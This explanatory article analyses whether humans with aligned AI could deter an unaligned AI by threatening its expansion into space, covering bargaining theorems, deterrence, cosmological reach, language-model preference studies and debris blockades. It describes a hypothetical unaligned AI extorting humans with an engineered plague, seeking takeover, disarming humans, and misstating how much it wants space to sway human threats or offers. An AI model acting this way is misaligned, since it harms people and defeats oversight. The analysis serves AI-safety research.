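# Threatening an Unaligned AI's Prospects of Expansion into Space

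## What is threatened, by whom and why

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an action by making its expected result worse for them. It is best known between nuclear-armed states, but in principle humans could also try it on an unaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers and humanity at large do not share. Such an AI might have little on Earth that it would mind losing. But if more resources would let it achieve more of what it wants, it might put great value on the reachable universe, which is all the matter and energy that a probe leaving now could ever reach, given the speed of light and cosmic expansion. A probe here is an uncrewed craft that can build industry, and more probes, from material at its destination. Humans with aligned AI, which acts for the humans it serves, including when they bargain or fight, could threaten the unaligned AI's prospects of expanding into space.

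Nobody has ever been in this situation, so the evidence consists of theorems, game models, physical estimates and analogies with how states have treated one another. The theorems hold only where their assumptions do, and the analogies may not carry over to an AI.

### The argument for a 99% share

The discussion usually starts from a case in *The strategy-stealing assumption* by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Can humans then expect at least 99% of the universe's resources to go to things they like?

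Christiano's hopeful answer depends on his strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that a similar-sized group of humans can do whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain influence over the long-run future, and can capture a similar amount. The influence has to be flexible, because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run and need to be able to decide later.

Most ways of gathering resources look easy to copy. If an unaligned AI makes money by trading, an aligned AI can make the same trades and pay the profits into a different account. Christiano thinks space changes little, since facts about distant stars determine what anyone can eventually achieve there. Leaving sooner would bring more within reach, but human decisions shift the departure by only decades, while astronomical events unfold over billions of years. The remaining conflict is therefore mostly over who gets which share.

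The 99% figure comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a constant-sum game, the players' gains always add up to the same total, which is 1 in a unit-sum game. Each player picks an action, and these actions determine each player's share, which is never negative. The shares may also depend on some unknown fact about the environment. The game is symmetric if swapping the players, along with their actions, swaps their shares and changes nothing else.

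Now let an unaligned AI control one player in every hundred, and humans the rest. The proof is short:

1. The humans divide their players into 99 groups, each as large as the AI's group.
2. Each group draws its actions at random from the same probability distribution that the AI uses, independently of the other groups.
3. All 100 groups are now interchangeable, so by symmetry each expects the same share.
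4. The shares add up to 1. Each group therefore expects 1/100, and the humans together expect 99/100.

For any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the expected shares, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies to the world only if several assumptions hold. The humans must know the AI's policy before they can copy it. Taylor also points out that the best way to gain resources depends on one's position, so the humans would have to adapt the AI's policy to their own, and it is not obvious how. A majority is not guaranteed a bonus for its size either. A commenter on Taylor's post noted that in some symmetric games a coalition of nearly two thirds of the players cannot get more than half. The proof also requires a constant sum, and the theorist Wei Dai has objected that space may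 not meet this condition.

Christiano thinks the assumption is not strictly true but is close enough to act on, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important, in his view, is that humans may be able to build smart AI but not aligned AI. That would also largely rule out the threat discussed here, since humans without aligned AI would have little hope of racing or blocking anything in space. Two of the other failures involve threats.

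### Threats that a majority cannot copy

Christiano calls one of them value-sensitive bargaining. Suppose 99% of agents hold values X and 1% hold values Y, and the Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split. Christiano says the X-agents can't do the same. To see why, assume that a failed threat leaves everyone with nothing. The Y-agents get 1% if they make no threat and 50% if their threat succeeds, so threatening is worthwhile if it has more than a 2% chance of working. The X-agents already expect 99%, so even if they demanded everything, they would need to be more than 99% sure of success for the threat to be worthwhile.

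Taylor's theorem does not allow for such a move. In a unit-sum game the players' shares always add up to one, so no outcome can destroy the world and reduce the total to zero.

The other failure is recklessness. Some agents may not care whether the world survives, so they can use productive but dangerous strategies that cautious agents avoid. Christiano counts commitments among these strategies. Committing in advance to a terrible act can help in a negotiation, but the agent may then have to sacrifice some part of the universe. An agent that would not much mind the sacrifice has less to lose by committing, and others will find its threat easier to believe.

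He has no strong view on how much this matters, but could imagine value-sensitive bargaining being "a big deal". He worries less about recklessness because deliberately killing everyone looks much easier than doing it by accident, though he adds that this is true of present technology and could change.

### Turning the threat round

In Christiano's example, a small party with little to lose extorts a large one. In the reverse case, humans with aligned AI threaten the unaligned AI's future in space and demand that it leave humanity alone or accept some division of resources.

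With a 99 to 1 advantage over unaligned AI, aligned AI would hardly need to make this threat because, as Christiano says, a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. The threat becomes relevant when an unaligned AI is strong enough that stopping it by force would be damaging or might fail, but aligned AI still has enough industry to affect what happens beyond Earth.

In that position the humans may have the advantage that the Y-agents had, because people care about many things besides the far future. Christiano counts this as a weakness, because an AI that devotes everything to long-run influence will outgrow humans who devote a tenth. In a standoff over galaxies it could be a strength, since the side that cares less about galaxies has less to lose. But some humans care about them a great deal, and an aligned AI would have to act for those humans too. The unaligned AI can also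 make threats on Earth. Christiano mentions an engineered plague, which would harm people but not machines.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) presents a bargaining model that suggests why humans might threaten an AI's expansion into space and not something nearer, such as its data centres. In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. An AI that does not care about humans will leave them something only because it needs what they supply or because they can hurt it. Humans can stay above their pre-AI standard of living only if the share of resources they need for that is smaller than d + g. Here d is the fraction of the AI's output that depends on human cooperation, and g is the output it would lose in a conflict, as a fraction of all it could produce with every resource at full productivity.

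Once the AI can do without people, d is zero and only g is left. Because g is a fraction, a fixed amount of damage counts for less as the AI's potential output grows. Wrecking a data centre might matter a lot to an AI confined to Earth but hardly at all to one that expects to own galaxies. A threat to its expansion does not shrink this way, because expansion accounts for most of what the AI could ever produce.

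Applying the model to space is an inference, though a fairly direct one, and it limits what humans could demand. In the model, an independent AI that gives up a share x of resources loses x of its output, so it will agree only if x is no larger than g. If the resources are the whole reachable universe, humans who can put 1% of the AI's prospects at risk can demand at most 1% of it. That is still vastly more than the Earth, so even a weak threat could be enough to secure humanity's safety at home, though not to obtain half the galaxies.

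Mohseni adds that if humans' only leverage is their power to do harm, the AI would be better off without them. It would also have a standing reason to disarm them first.

### Contest, deny, despoil

To contest is to compete for the same stars or galaxies by sending one's own probes or forces, as when an aligned AI races a rival's probes to the Andromeda galaxy. To deny is to stop a rival from leaving Earth or the Solar System, or from reaching its targets, as when an aligned AI shoots down every unauthorised launch. To despoil is to destroy or use up resources so that nobody can benefit from them, for example by wrecking a star system's planets before the rival arrives.

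How much humans would sacrifice by carrying out the threat varies a great deal. They may want distant galaxies for themselves, in which case they would sacrifice nothing by competing for them, and the AI would have every reason to expect them to do so. Whether this would hurt the AI depends on which side has more resources. In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg finds that when two groups from the same species race for the universe and can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources completely preempts the other. Humans could take nearly everything if they had more resources than the AI, but if they had fewer, they would lose the race even if they carried out the threat.

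Denying an unaligned AI expansion into space requires someone to stop it there, and there may be no one in a position to do so. The forum post *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes how this could happen. Companies, police forces and militaries may control the aligned AIs, and their mandates may not extend to settling space. A hostile AI that escaped could then gather resources there unopposed.

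The threat to despoil galaxies is the one humans seem least likely to carry out. By the time they came to act on it, the threat would already have failed, and ruining a galaxy would gain them nothing.

Few writers discuss any of this as a threat against an AI. One exception is a minor forum post, *Strategies to prevent AI annihilation*, which proposes that if an AI goes rogue, humans broadcast a message into deep space: "If you encounter an expanding intelligence emerging from Earth, destroy it." This works only if someone out there receives the message and is willing to act on it. Beyond these few discussions, anyone judging the idea has to piece it together from work on space settlement, bargaining and space governance, most of it written to address other questions.

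### How deterrence works

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial. A paper from the Royal Australian Navy (2025) credits the definition of the latter to the political scientist Glenn Snyder, writing in 1960. Punishment threatens to inflict costs on an attacker. Denial threatens to withhold whatever the attacker hoped to gain. The reference article *Deterrence theory* gives a simple condition for a threat to work:

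(probability that the deterrer carries out the threat × cost to the attacker) > (probability that the attack succeeds × benefit to the attacker)

Punishment raises the left side and denial lowers the right.

Threatening to deny an AI access to space can be deterrence by denial or by punishment, depending on what the humans want to prevent. If they want to prevent expansion itself, blocking launches is denial, because it stops the AI from getting what it wants. If they want to keep the AI from seizing power on Earth, the threat is one of punishment, because the AI would lose access to space as a penalty for seizing power.

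The left side of the formula shows why a threat needs both capability and credibility. Suppose humans could destroy half of the AI's prospects, but the AI sees only a 2% chance that they would. The threat is then equivalent to a certain loss of 1% of its prospects. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a credible commitment as one that other actors believe its maker will carry out. One way to make a threat credible is to give up the ability to back down. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes agents that hand their remaining decisions to a successor, or adopt a particular decision theory, and then let the other side verify it. An unaligned AI could use the same methods for extortion.

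The closest analogue to this threat on Earth is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for states to deter each other's dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and that sabotage may not be able to prevent progress. Both objections also apply to threatening an AI's expansion into space. Humans would have to specify exactly which act triggers a response and be able to detect it.

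The formula leaves out what happens to a target that gives in. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that coercion needs a credible promise of restraint as well as a credible threat. In *The Art of Coercion*, Reid Pauly finds that strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time, and argues that targets often resist because they expect punishment even if they comply. He describes an assurance dilemma, in which making a threat more believable makes the promise not to carry it out less believable. The deep-space broadcast is an extreme case because nobody can recall a signal travelling at the speed of light. Once humans have sent it, the AI gains nothing by behaving well.

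### What has to be true

For the threat to work, four things have to hold:

- The AI values distant resources, and enough that losing them outweighs what it would gain by defiance.
- Humans with aligned AI can affect whether it gets them.
- The AI believes that they would carry out the threat, even at some cost to themselves.
- The AI expects something better if it complies, and trusts the humans to deliver it.

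These conditions are hard to satisfy together. An AI that gets little extra value from each galaxy has little to fear from losing one. It might be easier to pay than to threaten. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that an AI that is risk-averse about resources will cooperate, roughly, when it thinks it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling. An AI that wants every galaxy is easier to threaten, but it would take much more to satisfy.

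The AI could also doubt that humans would deliver the promised reward, since that would mean letting a powerful unaligned AI leave for space with real resources, which many humans would fear. Humans would have doubts too, because a party whose power is growing cannot easily commit to honouring today's terms later. Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that such commitment problems are especially likely between humans and AI. Mohseni advises settling binding terms early, while humans can still halt the transition to more capable, independent AI.

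Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests that a powerful AI whose preferences scale with the amount of resources might need to be offered a substantial fraction of control over the future before it preferred a deal to a takeover attempt. It might need an even larger offer if it doubts that humans will keep their promise. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they won't, an offer of 20% of the reachable universe is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 10%.

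## How much space can be reached, and whether an AI would care

A threat to block an AI's expansion into space can deprive it only of the space it could otherwise have reached, and works only if the AI wants to expand that far. Astronomers can estimate quite well how much space is reachable. The AI's goals are harder to know because nobody has built it yet. The best available approach is to work out how AIs with various goals would respond to such a threat, and to look at what today's language models seem to prefer.

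### The edge of the reachable universe

Space is expanding, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Gravity holds galaxies and clusters together, so the gaps between clusters grow but the Milky Way does not. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) works out the consequences under the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, in which a constant "dark energy" speeds up the expansion. In the long run, distances between clusters double every 12 billion years. Light aimed at a sufficiently distant galaxy never arrives, because the gap ahead of it grows faster than the light can cross it.

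To find the limit, it helps to mark every galaxy on a map at its present distance and leave it there. Let a(t) be the scale of space at time t compared with today. In a short time dt light covers a distance c dt, which takes up only c dt/a(t) on the map, because space has stretched since the map was drawn. Adding up all the steps from now into the infinite future gives the farthest that light can get:

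R = ∫ c dt / a(t) ≈ 16.5 billion light years

The sum is finite because a(t) eventually grows exponentially, so there is a limit to the distance that can be reached, which cosmologists call the event horizon. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) and Ord both put it at a redshift of about 1.8, which means light now arriving from a galaxy at that distance has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field photograph are already beyond it.

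Ord estimates that the sphere contains about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Those galaxies are less than 5% of the ones astronomers can currently observe. He also warns that about 98% of all matter is dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and nobody knows how to use either.

Probes have to travel slower than light, and this costs more than one might expect. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how far a probe would get if it accelerated once and then coasted:

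| Launch speed | Farthest distance reached | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million |
| 80% of light speed | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million |
| 99% of light speed | 13.3 billion light years | 4.1 billion |

Even the last figure is far below Ord's 20 billion, partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies and partly because their probes fall short of the event horizon. The expansion of space also slows a coasting probe, so one launched at half the speed of light gets only about a quarter as far as light would. But according to *Space races*, a probe that starts at half light speed and pauses every billion years to accelerate again gets 86% farther, which brings more than six times the volume within reach.

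An AI limited to coasting at half the speed of light would reach less than 3% of the galaxies it could reach at 99%. Humans could in principle do enormous damage to its prospects just by keeping its probes slow, but this looks difficult, since Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the whole launch would take about six hours of the Sun's energy output.

How much of this territory matters to an AI may depend on whether it needs anything sent back. Ord points out that a traveller at light speed can go at most half the distance to the edge, about 8.2 billion light years, and still return or send home a signal that arrives. That region is an eighth of the reachable volume and contains around 2 billion galaxies. An AI that wants the universe to contain more of something can value all 20 billion reachable galaxies. If an AI cares only about what it receives, such as materials or the results of computations,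 seven eighths of the reachable universe is useless to it.

### What a delay costs

The radius of the reachable sphere shrinks by about one light year every year. Since volume goes with the cube of the radius, the yearly loss is 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in 5 billion. Ord puts this at about three galaxies a year. His estimates for much longer delays leave roughly these shares of today's reachable galaxies still within reach:

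| Length of delay | Share still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | 0.0000003% |

At the end of that period, only the Local Group, the cluster of 55 galaxies that includes the Milky Way, remains reachable. The percentages hardly change for slower probes, as long as they travel at no less than 2% of the speed of light.

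If humans carried out a threat to keep an AI from launching anything for 50 years, the AI would lose about 150 galaxies out of 20 billion, or one part in 100 million. If it is patient and simply wants as many galaxies as possible, it should defy the humans whenever doing so improves its chances of success by more than that. Ord makes the same calculation for humanity and concludes that waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of surviving until launch by one part in 5 billion. Better engines are another reason to wait. *Space races* finds that on a journey of a billion light years at close to light speed, making the probe faster by about one part in a billion makes up for a one-year delay.

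Christiano's remark that a few decades make little difference therefore holds up well. Unfortunately, they also make little difference to a patient AI, so threatening only to delay its expansion by years or decades provides almost no leverage.

An AI that wants to compute as much as possible might have even less reason to hurry to use the resources it claims, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the same energy could support a trillion times as much computation, though he notes that hardware may not work at such temperatures and that other researchers have questioned the strategy of waiting.

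A delay can still hurt the AI if a rival leaves first or if the AI is in danger while it waits. If humans had a 1% chance each year of finding and shutting it down, it would have only a 61% chance of lasting 50 years, and would lose 39% of its expected future. The loss from cosmic expansion is trivial by comparison. Humans who want to use delay as a threat would therefore have to make the AI worry about what they will do during it.

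All these figures assume that dark energy stays constant, but some of the evidence reported in 2026 suggests that it doesn't. In June, Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported that astronomers were relieved to find the expansion still speeding up. In September, Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, described a catalogue of exploding white dwarfs that suggests dark energy changes over time. Both can be true, since dark energy could be changing and still be accelerating the expansion. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) covers a 20-year galaxy survey whose final results do not quite fit the standard model. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will eventually reverse and the universe collapse.

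How much space an AI could reach depends partly on w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. In the standard cosmological model, w is exactly −1. Ord says that any value between −1 and −1/3 would leave the picture roughly as it is, with a finite number of reachable galaxies. Above −1/3 there would be no limit, although an AI would probably run into other civilisations eventually and have to stop there. Below −1 the universe's expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, leaving much less time to do anything. The estimate of reachable space could therefore change, but the conclusion about delay is less likely to, because a few decades would be a small part of the available time in any of these futures unless the end came remarkably soon.

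### What different AIs would lose

The simplest assumption is that an AI's utility is linear in resources, so twice as many galaxies are twice as good. Its utility is then u(x) = x, where x is its share of the reachable universe. If humans cut that share from 100% to 10%, the AI loses 90% of its utility.

A small share of the reachable universe might nearly satisfy an AI. One utility function with this property is u(x) = x/(x + 0.01), where x is the share the AI gets. With the whole reachable universe, its utility is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. With a tenth of it, its utility is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.91. Losing nine tenths of the reachable universe lowers this AI's utility by only about 8%.

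The satiable AI would also accept a much smaller share of space in return for not trying to seize everything. Suppose that each AI has a 50% chance of succeeding and will get nothing if it fails. The linear AI would want half of the reachable universe in exchange for not trying, while the satiable one would settle for about 1%. The satiable AI is also less moved by a threat to take most of space away. This may still be good news for humans overall, since they would hardly need the threat against an AI that would settle for so little.

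Complete denial, however, would hurt even the satiable AI in this example. It is only half satisfied with 1% of the reachable universe, or 200 million galaxies, so confinement to the Solar System would leave it with practically nothing, and about as badly off as the linear AI. The threat's force depends on whether it would leave the AI with less than it needs to be nearly content. If a single planet were enough, the AI would scarcely notice if humans blocked every launch forever. An AI that needs a few million galaxies would mind such a blockade very much, but would care little if a rival took half of the reachable galaxies.

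Discounting makes distance matter as well as quantity. Suppose that an AI values each year's results 1% less than the previous year's. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so even at light speed the AI would have to multiply the galaxy's value by 0.99 two and a half million times. The result is a decimal point followed by more than 10,000 zeros. The reachable universe has at most 10²³ stars, far too few to make up for that factor, so other galaxies are worthless to this AI.

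Nearby stars are not. After 100 years the AI still counts a star at 37% of its full value. *Space races* uses a density of 0.004 solar systems per cubic light year for this part of the galaxy. If the AI could expand at light speed in every direction, and if each star's value depended only on when it arrived, the total would be

∫ 4πr² × 0.004 × 0.99^r dr ≈ 100,000

Space would be worth as much to this AI as about 100,000 solar systems received today, with nearly all of that value lying within 1,000 light years. At a discount rate of 10%, the total drops to about 86 solar systems. Even a fairly impatient AI could therefore want to leave the Solar System. Humans could threaten it by contesting or blocking its way to the nearest stars, but they would gain nothing by threatening its access to distant galaxies.

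If an AI discounts the future by 1% a year, a 50-year delay reduces the value it expects from space by 39%. A 1% yearly risk of being shut down would have the same effect, because risk and impatience are mathematically alike. Even an AI with no impatience might therefore discount the future if it expected someone to take or destroy its property first. This effect would fade if it expected to become safe from such threats at some point.

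Finally, an AI may care only about its current task, such as finishing a piece of software. It might want more computers for the job, or want nobody to switch it off before it finishes, but a star it could reach in a hundred years would be no use to it. To deter it, humans would have to threaten the task instead.

The table compares these four AIs under three threats, assuming travel at light speed. In the first column, humans take the most distant resources and leave the nearest tenth.

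| What the AI wants | Loses 90% of the reachable universe | Leaves 50 years late | Never leaves the Solar System |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible, however late | Loses 90% | Loses one part in 100 million | Loses nearly everything |
| As above, but half satisfied with 1% | Loses 8% | Loses one part in 10 billion | Loses nearly everything |
| As much as possible, discounted by 1% a year | Loses practically nothing | Loses 39% | Loses nearly everything |
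| To finish its current task | Loses nothing | Loses nothing | Loses nothing |

Only the first AI would much mind losing distant galaxies. One argument for expecting such an AI is that selection favors patient agents. Agents that care about the far future will save and invest, while those that don't will spend, so the patient ones should end up with most of the long-run influence. Humans who also care about other things would lose influence in the same way, though Christiano suggests in his post that this may give unaligned AI only a one-time advantage. Wei Dai replied in a comment that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the universe's potential value.

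Selection of this sort takes time, though. An AI that came into conflict with humans soon after it was trained would have whatever preferences the training had produced. A long competition among many AIs would favour patience much more strongly.

### What language models choose

Current language models give some idea of what training produces. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 of them which outcome they preferred in pairs drawn from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, and looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers.

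The researchers found that larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, the probability that preferences among three outcomes were circular (A over B, B over C and C over A) was below 1%. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities carry over to other settings, though many answers did not match them.

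To measure time discounting, the same study offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000 after two years, for example, the model valued money two years away at half as much as money now. The researchers then compared two types of curve. Under exponential discounting, value falls by the same percentage every year, as in the 1% example above. Under hyperbolic discounting, a sum x after a delay d is worth x/(1 + kd), where k sets the steepness, so the percentage lost each year shrinks as the delay grows.

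The answers of GPT-4o, a model now several generations old, fitted the hyperbolic curve closely and the exponential one poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale while the exponential fit got worse. Mazeika and colleagues excluded from the main analysis any models whose answers gave no consistent curve. They take the result to mean that larger models place considerable weight on the future.

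The earlier study *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted the same hyperbolic formula to choices involving up to $1,000 and delays of one month to 50 years. All the models it tested discounted the future more steeply than humans do. This is consistent with the later result, because a hyperbolic curve can also be steep. Hyperbolic discounting alone does not show that a model is patient over any particular period.

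Over astronomical distances, however, the shape of the discount curve matters far more than its steepness. Suppose two AIs both value something at half if it comes ten years late, but one discounts exponentially and the other hyperbolically. The exponential one would value anything in Andromeda at a fraction of its present value with about 75,000 zeros after the decimal point. The hyperbolic one would divide the value by only about 250,000. If Andromeda has 250 billion stars, roughly the number in the Milky Way, it would be worth as much to the hyperbolic AI as a million stars today. The number of stars within a given distance grows with the cube of that distance, while the value of each star falls only in proportion to its distance, so the most distant galaxies would account for most of the total value. Even a quite impatient hyperbolic AI could therefore have a great deal to lose from a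 threat against its expansion.

Relying on this would be rash. Mazeika and colleagues tested delays of up to five years, and the journey to Andromeda would take at least 2.5 million years. Many curves that nearly match over five years would differ completely over that span.

The same study also bears on satiation. When models compared different numbers of a good, such as human lives in various countries, their utility often fitted a logarithmic curve very well, meaning that each tenfold increase added the same amount. If an AI valued stars this way and started with one, the 10²² or so in the reachable universe would amount to 22 tenfold steps. The Milky Way alone would provide more than 11 of them. Losing 90% of the reachable universe would take away one step, less than 5% of the AI's gain from expansion, whereas confinement to the Solar System would take away all 22. Such an AI would be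 in a position fairly close to the satiable AI's, and humans' best threat would be a complete blockade. But the models were not valuing stars, and there is again no good reason to trust the curve so far beyond the quantities in the questions.

A threat presents the AI with a lottery, so it also matters how models treat uncertain outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about gambles such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. A model that reasons this way should take seriously even a small chance of a very large loss. It can still be risk-averse about money. With logarithmic utility, for example, it would prefer a certain $50 to an even chance of $90 or $10, although both average $50.

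The study's closest test of expansionist goals is its work on power and reproduction. The researchers scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI and how much they would help it spread AIs similar to itself. They then checked whether models preferred the outcomes with higher scores. Models of all sizes had a moderate preference for non-coercive power, while larger models were strongly averse to coercive power, with some exceptions. Models also had a moderate preference for spreading similar AIs, with scores above 50% for some models. The researchers describe this work as preliminary.

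None of these measurements shows how much a model would give up for a distant galaxy. A more direct test might offer it a choice between certain control of one galaxy and a 10% chance of controlling a hundred, with arrival times ranging from decades to billions of years. A patient AI whose utility is linear in the number of galaxies it controls would take the gamble regardless of arrival time, while an AI that one galaxy nearly satisfied would refuse it.

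Even then, the answers would only be stated choices. A language model has no use for money, and may prefer $1,000 now only because it learned from human writing, where people talk that way. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of different models become more alike as the models grow, and suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. If so, an AI that got its goals differently, for instance through long training on tasks where extra resources always helped, might want quite different things. The experiments are therefore better evidence about successors trained in similar ways than about an arbitrary unaligned AI.

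A capable AI might also have reasons to lie about how much it wants space. If it knew that humans were deciding what to threaten it with, it would do well to seem indifferent to space, but if they were deciding how much of space to offer it, it would do well to seem to want a lot. Humans who were considering both would have trouble knowing whether its answers overstated or understated what it wanted.

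## Engineering estimates of blocking departure from Earth and the Solar System

A patient AI would lose almost nothing from a delay of a few decades. A blockade would therefore have to be nearly perfect and last almost indefinitely, unless humans used the time to find a more permanent solution, such as shutting the AI down or settling other star systems themselves.

Nobody has tried to blockade a planet, so the estimates come from simple collision models, studies of missile defence and guesses about how fast industry could grow in space. They are rougher for blockades farther from Earth.

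### Could debris close the sky?

Nearly 15,000 tonnes of human-made objects orbit the Earth, and at orbital speed even a fragment too small to track can wreck a spacecraft. Collisions create fragments that cause more collisions, and a runaway chain of them is called Kessler syndrome. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), which its author calls a rough research note, examines whether accidental or deliberately placed debris could stop rockets from leaving Earth.

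The model treats low Earth orbit as a shell with fragments spread evenly through it. A rocket crossing the shell can expect this number of hits:

H = n × σ × v × T

Here n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the rocket's cross-sectional area, v is its speed relative to the fragments and T is the time it spends among them. If hits are independent and any one of them is fatal, the rocket's chance of getting through is e^(−H).

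Satellites provide a rough estimate of the current hit rate. A satellite that could not manoeuvre would suffer a fatal hit about once in 1,000 to 10,000 years, or very roughly 10⁻¹¹ hits per square metre per second. At that rate, the expected number of hits on a rocket with a cross-section of 100 square metres that takes 500 seconds to cross the shell is 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one fatal collision in two million launches. The risk is tiny because the rocket is exposed for only about eight minutes, while a satellite is exposed for years.

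To see how bad an accident could get, Forethought supposes that decades' worth of satellites break up, that collisions reduce all the wreckage to the most dangerous sizes, and that there is 50 times as much of it as current launch rates would suggest. This makes space about 500,000 times as dangerous as it is now. Even so, a rocket would be hit 0.25 times on average and would get through 78% of the time, so each successful departure would take about 1.28 launches.

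*Space Debris and Launch Denial* looks much more optimistic than *Space Sustainability* (2026), which warns that debris could make access to orbit dangerous or even impossible. The two are compatible, because staying in orbit is much harder than passing through it. In the case with 0.25 hits per launch, the expected rate of fatal hits on a typical satellite would be about 100 a year. Humans would lose the use of low orbit, but an AI bound for another galaxy would not need to stay there.

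Deliberate debris could be much worse, because the number of launches needed for one rocket to escape rises exponentially with the number of expected hits. A rocket has a 37% chance of surviving a zone with one expected hit. Crossing a zone with ten expected hits is like crossing ten of those zones in a row, so the rocket's chance of surviving is about one in 22,000.

| Expected hits per launch | Average launches per success | The same, if shields stop 99% of fatal hits |
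|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 2.7 |

To estimate how much debris this would take, the study makes worst-case assumptions about fragment size and treats every hit as fatal, which gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ expected hits per kilogram. At that rate, 100 hits would require about 590 million kilograms, or 590,000 tonnes. Forethought gets almost the same number of kilograms but converts it to 58,000 tonnes, which it rounds to 60,000. The converted figure is too low by a factor of ten, and the error carries over into the study's figures for ten hits, the number of launches and the cost.

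There is also an inconsistency that has the opposite effect. The coefficient assumes that the rocket meets 1,000 kilometres' worth of debris, the thickness of the shell. But the fragments move at around 10 kilometres per second relative to the rocket, so in 500 seconds it meets 5,000 kilometres' worth, as the study's estimate for today implies. With that distance, 100 hits would take about 120,000 tonnes.

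The corrected total is therefore two to ten times the published one. Rockets carried about 2,000 tonnes of payload into orbit in 2024. At that rate, launching even the lower figure would take 60 years, though a much larger space industry could do it sooner. Forethought also expects the real requirement to be perhaps 10 to 1,000 times its worst case, since not every fragment would be the ideal size or do fatal damage.

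### Why debris probably would not hold an AI

Shields are the main reason to doubt that debris could block access to space. As the last column of the table shows, a shield that stops 99% of fatal hits gives an otherwise impossible launch a 37% chance of success. The blocker could respond with a hundred times as much debris, but would then need tens of millions of tonnes instead of hundreds of thousands.

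The International Space Station already has shields of this kind, called Whipple shields, in which a thin outer sheet shatters an incoming fragment and a wall behind it absorbs the debris. For a fragment one centimetre across, Forethought calculates that the wall would need to be 0.66 centimetres of aluminium. (The calculation omits a term for the fragment's mass, and including it gives about 0.8 centimetres.) Covering SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would then take 10 to 13 tonnes of metal, compared with about 75 tonnes for a solid wall with no outer sheet. The rocket's two stages weigh around 30 tonnes empty, so the added weight is a serious burden, but its tank walls are already half a centimetre thick and could serve as part of the shield.

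Larger rockets would be less affected, because surface area grows more slowly than volume. But a heavier rocket needs more fuel, and it is unclear how well shields would withstand the worst materials at these speeds. The study concludes that the escaping rockets would more likely than not eventually succeed.

A blocker would also struggle to act in secret. Launch sites are difficult to hide and vulnerable to sabotage, and satellite makers and launch companies already inspect payloads. Anyone who filled low orbit with debris would wreck an industry worth around a trillion dollars, along with their own satellites. They could expect the rest of the world to retaliate or to rush craft out before the debris blocked the way.

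An unaligned AI might not care about any of this except the sabotage, but humans would care a lot. If humans did the blocking, they would also lose the satellites they use to watch for missile launches and check compliance with arms agreements, just when they most needed to see what the AI was doing.

Air resistance eventually brings debris down, and it removes the smallest fragments fastest. At an altitude of 500 kilometres, pieces a few millimetres across stay in orbit for only days to months. To maintain a permanent blockade, people would have to keep adding debris, even though the debris already in orbit would make it hard for them to launch anything. If they gave up after a century, a patient AI would have lost very little.

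### Weapons in orbit

Clayton Swope argues that space is much easier to disrupt than to close in *Can Space Be Disrupted Like the Strait of Hormuz?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS. Iran effectively closed the strait to shipping without controlling the sea or the air, using a little force and the threat of more. Swope argues that low orbit is a similar choke point. Nearly 80% of working satellites fly below 800 kilometres, within reach of many ballistic missiles, and about 30 countries had such missiles in 2023.

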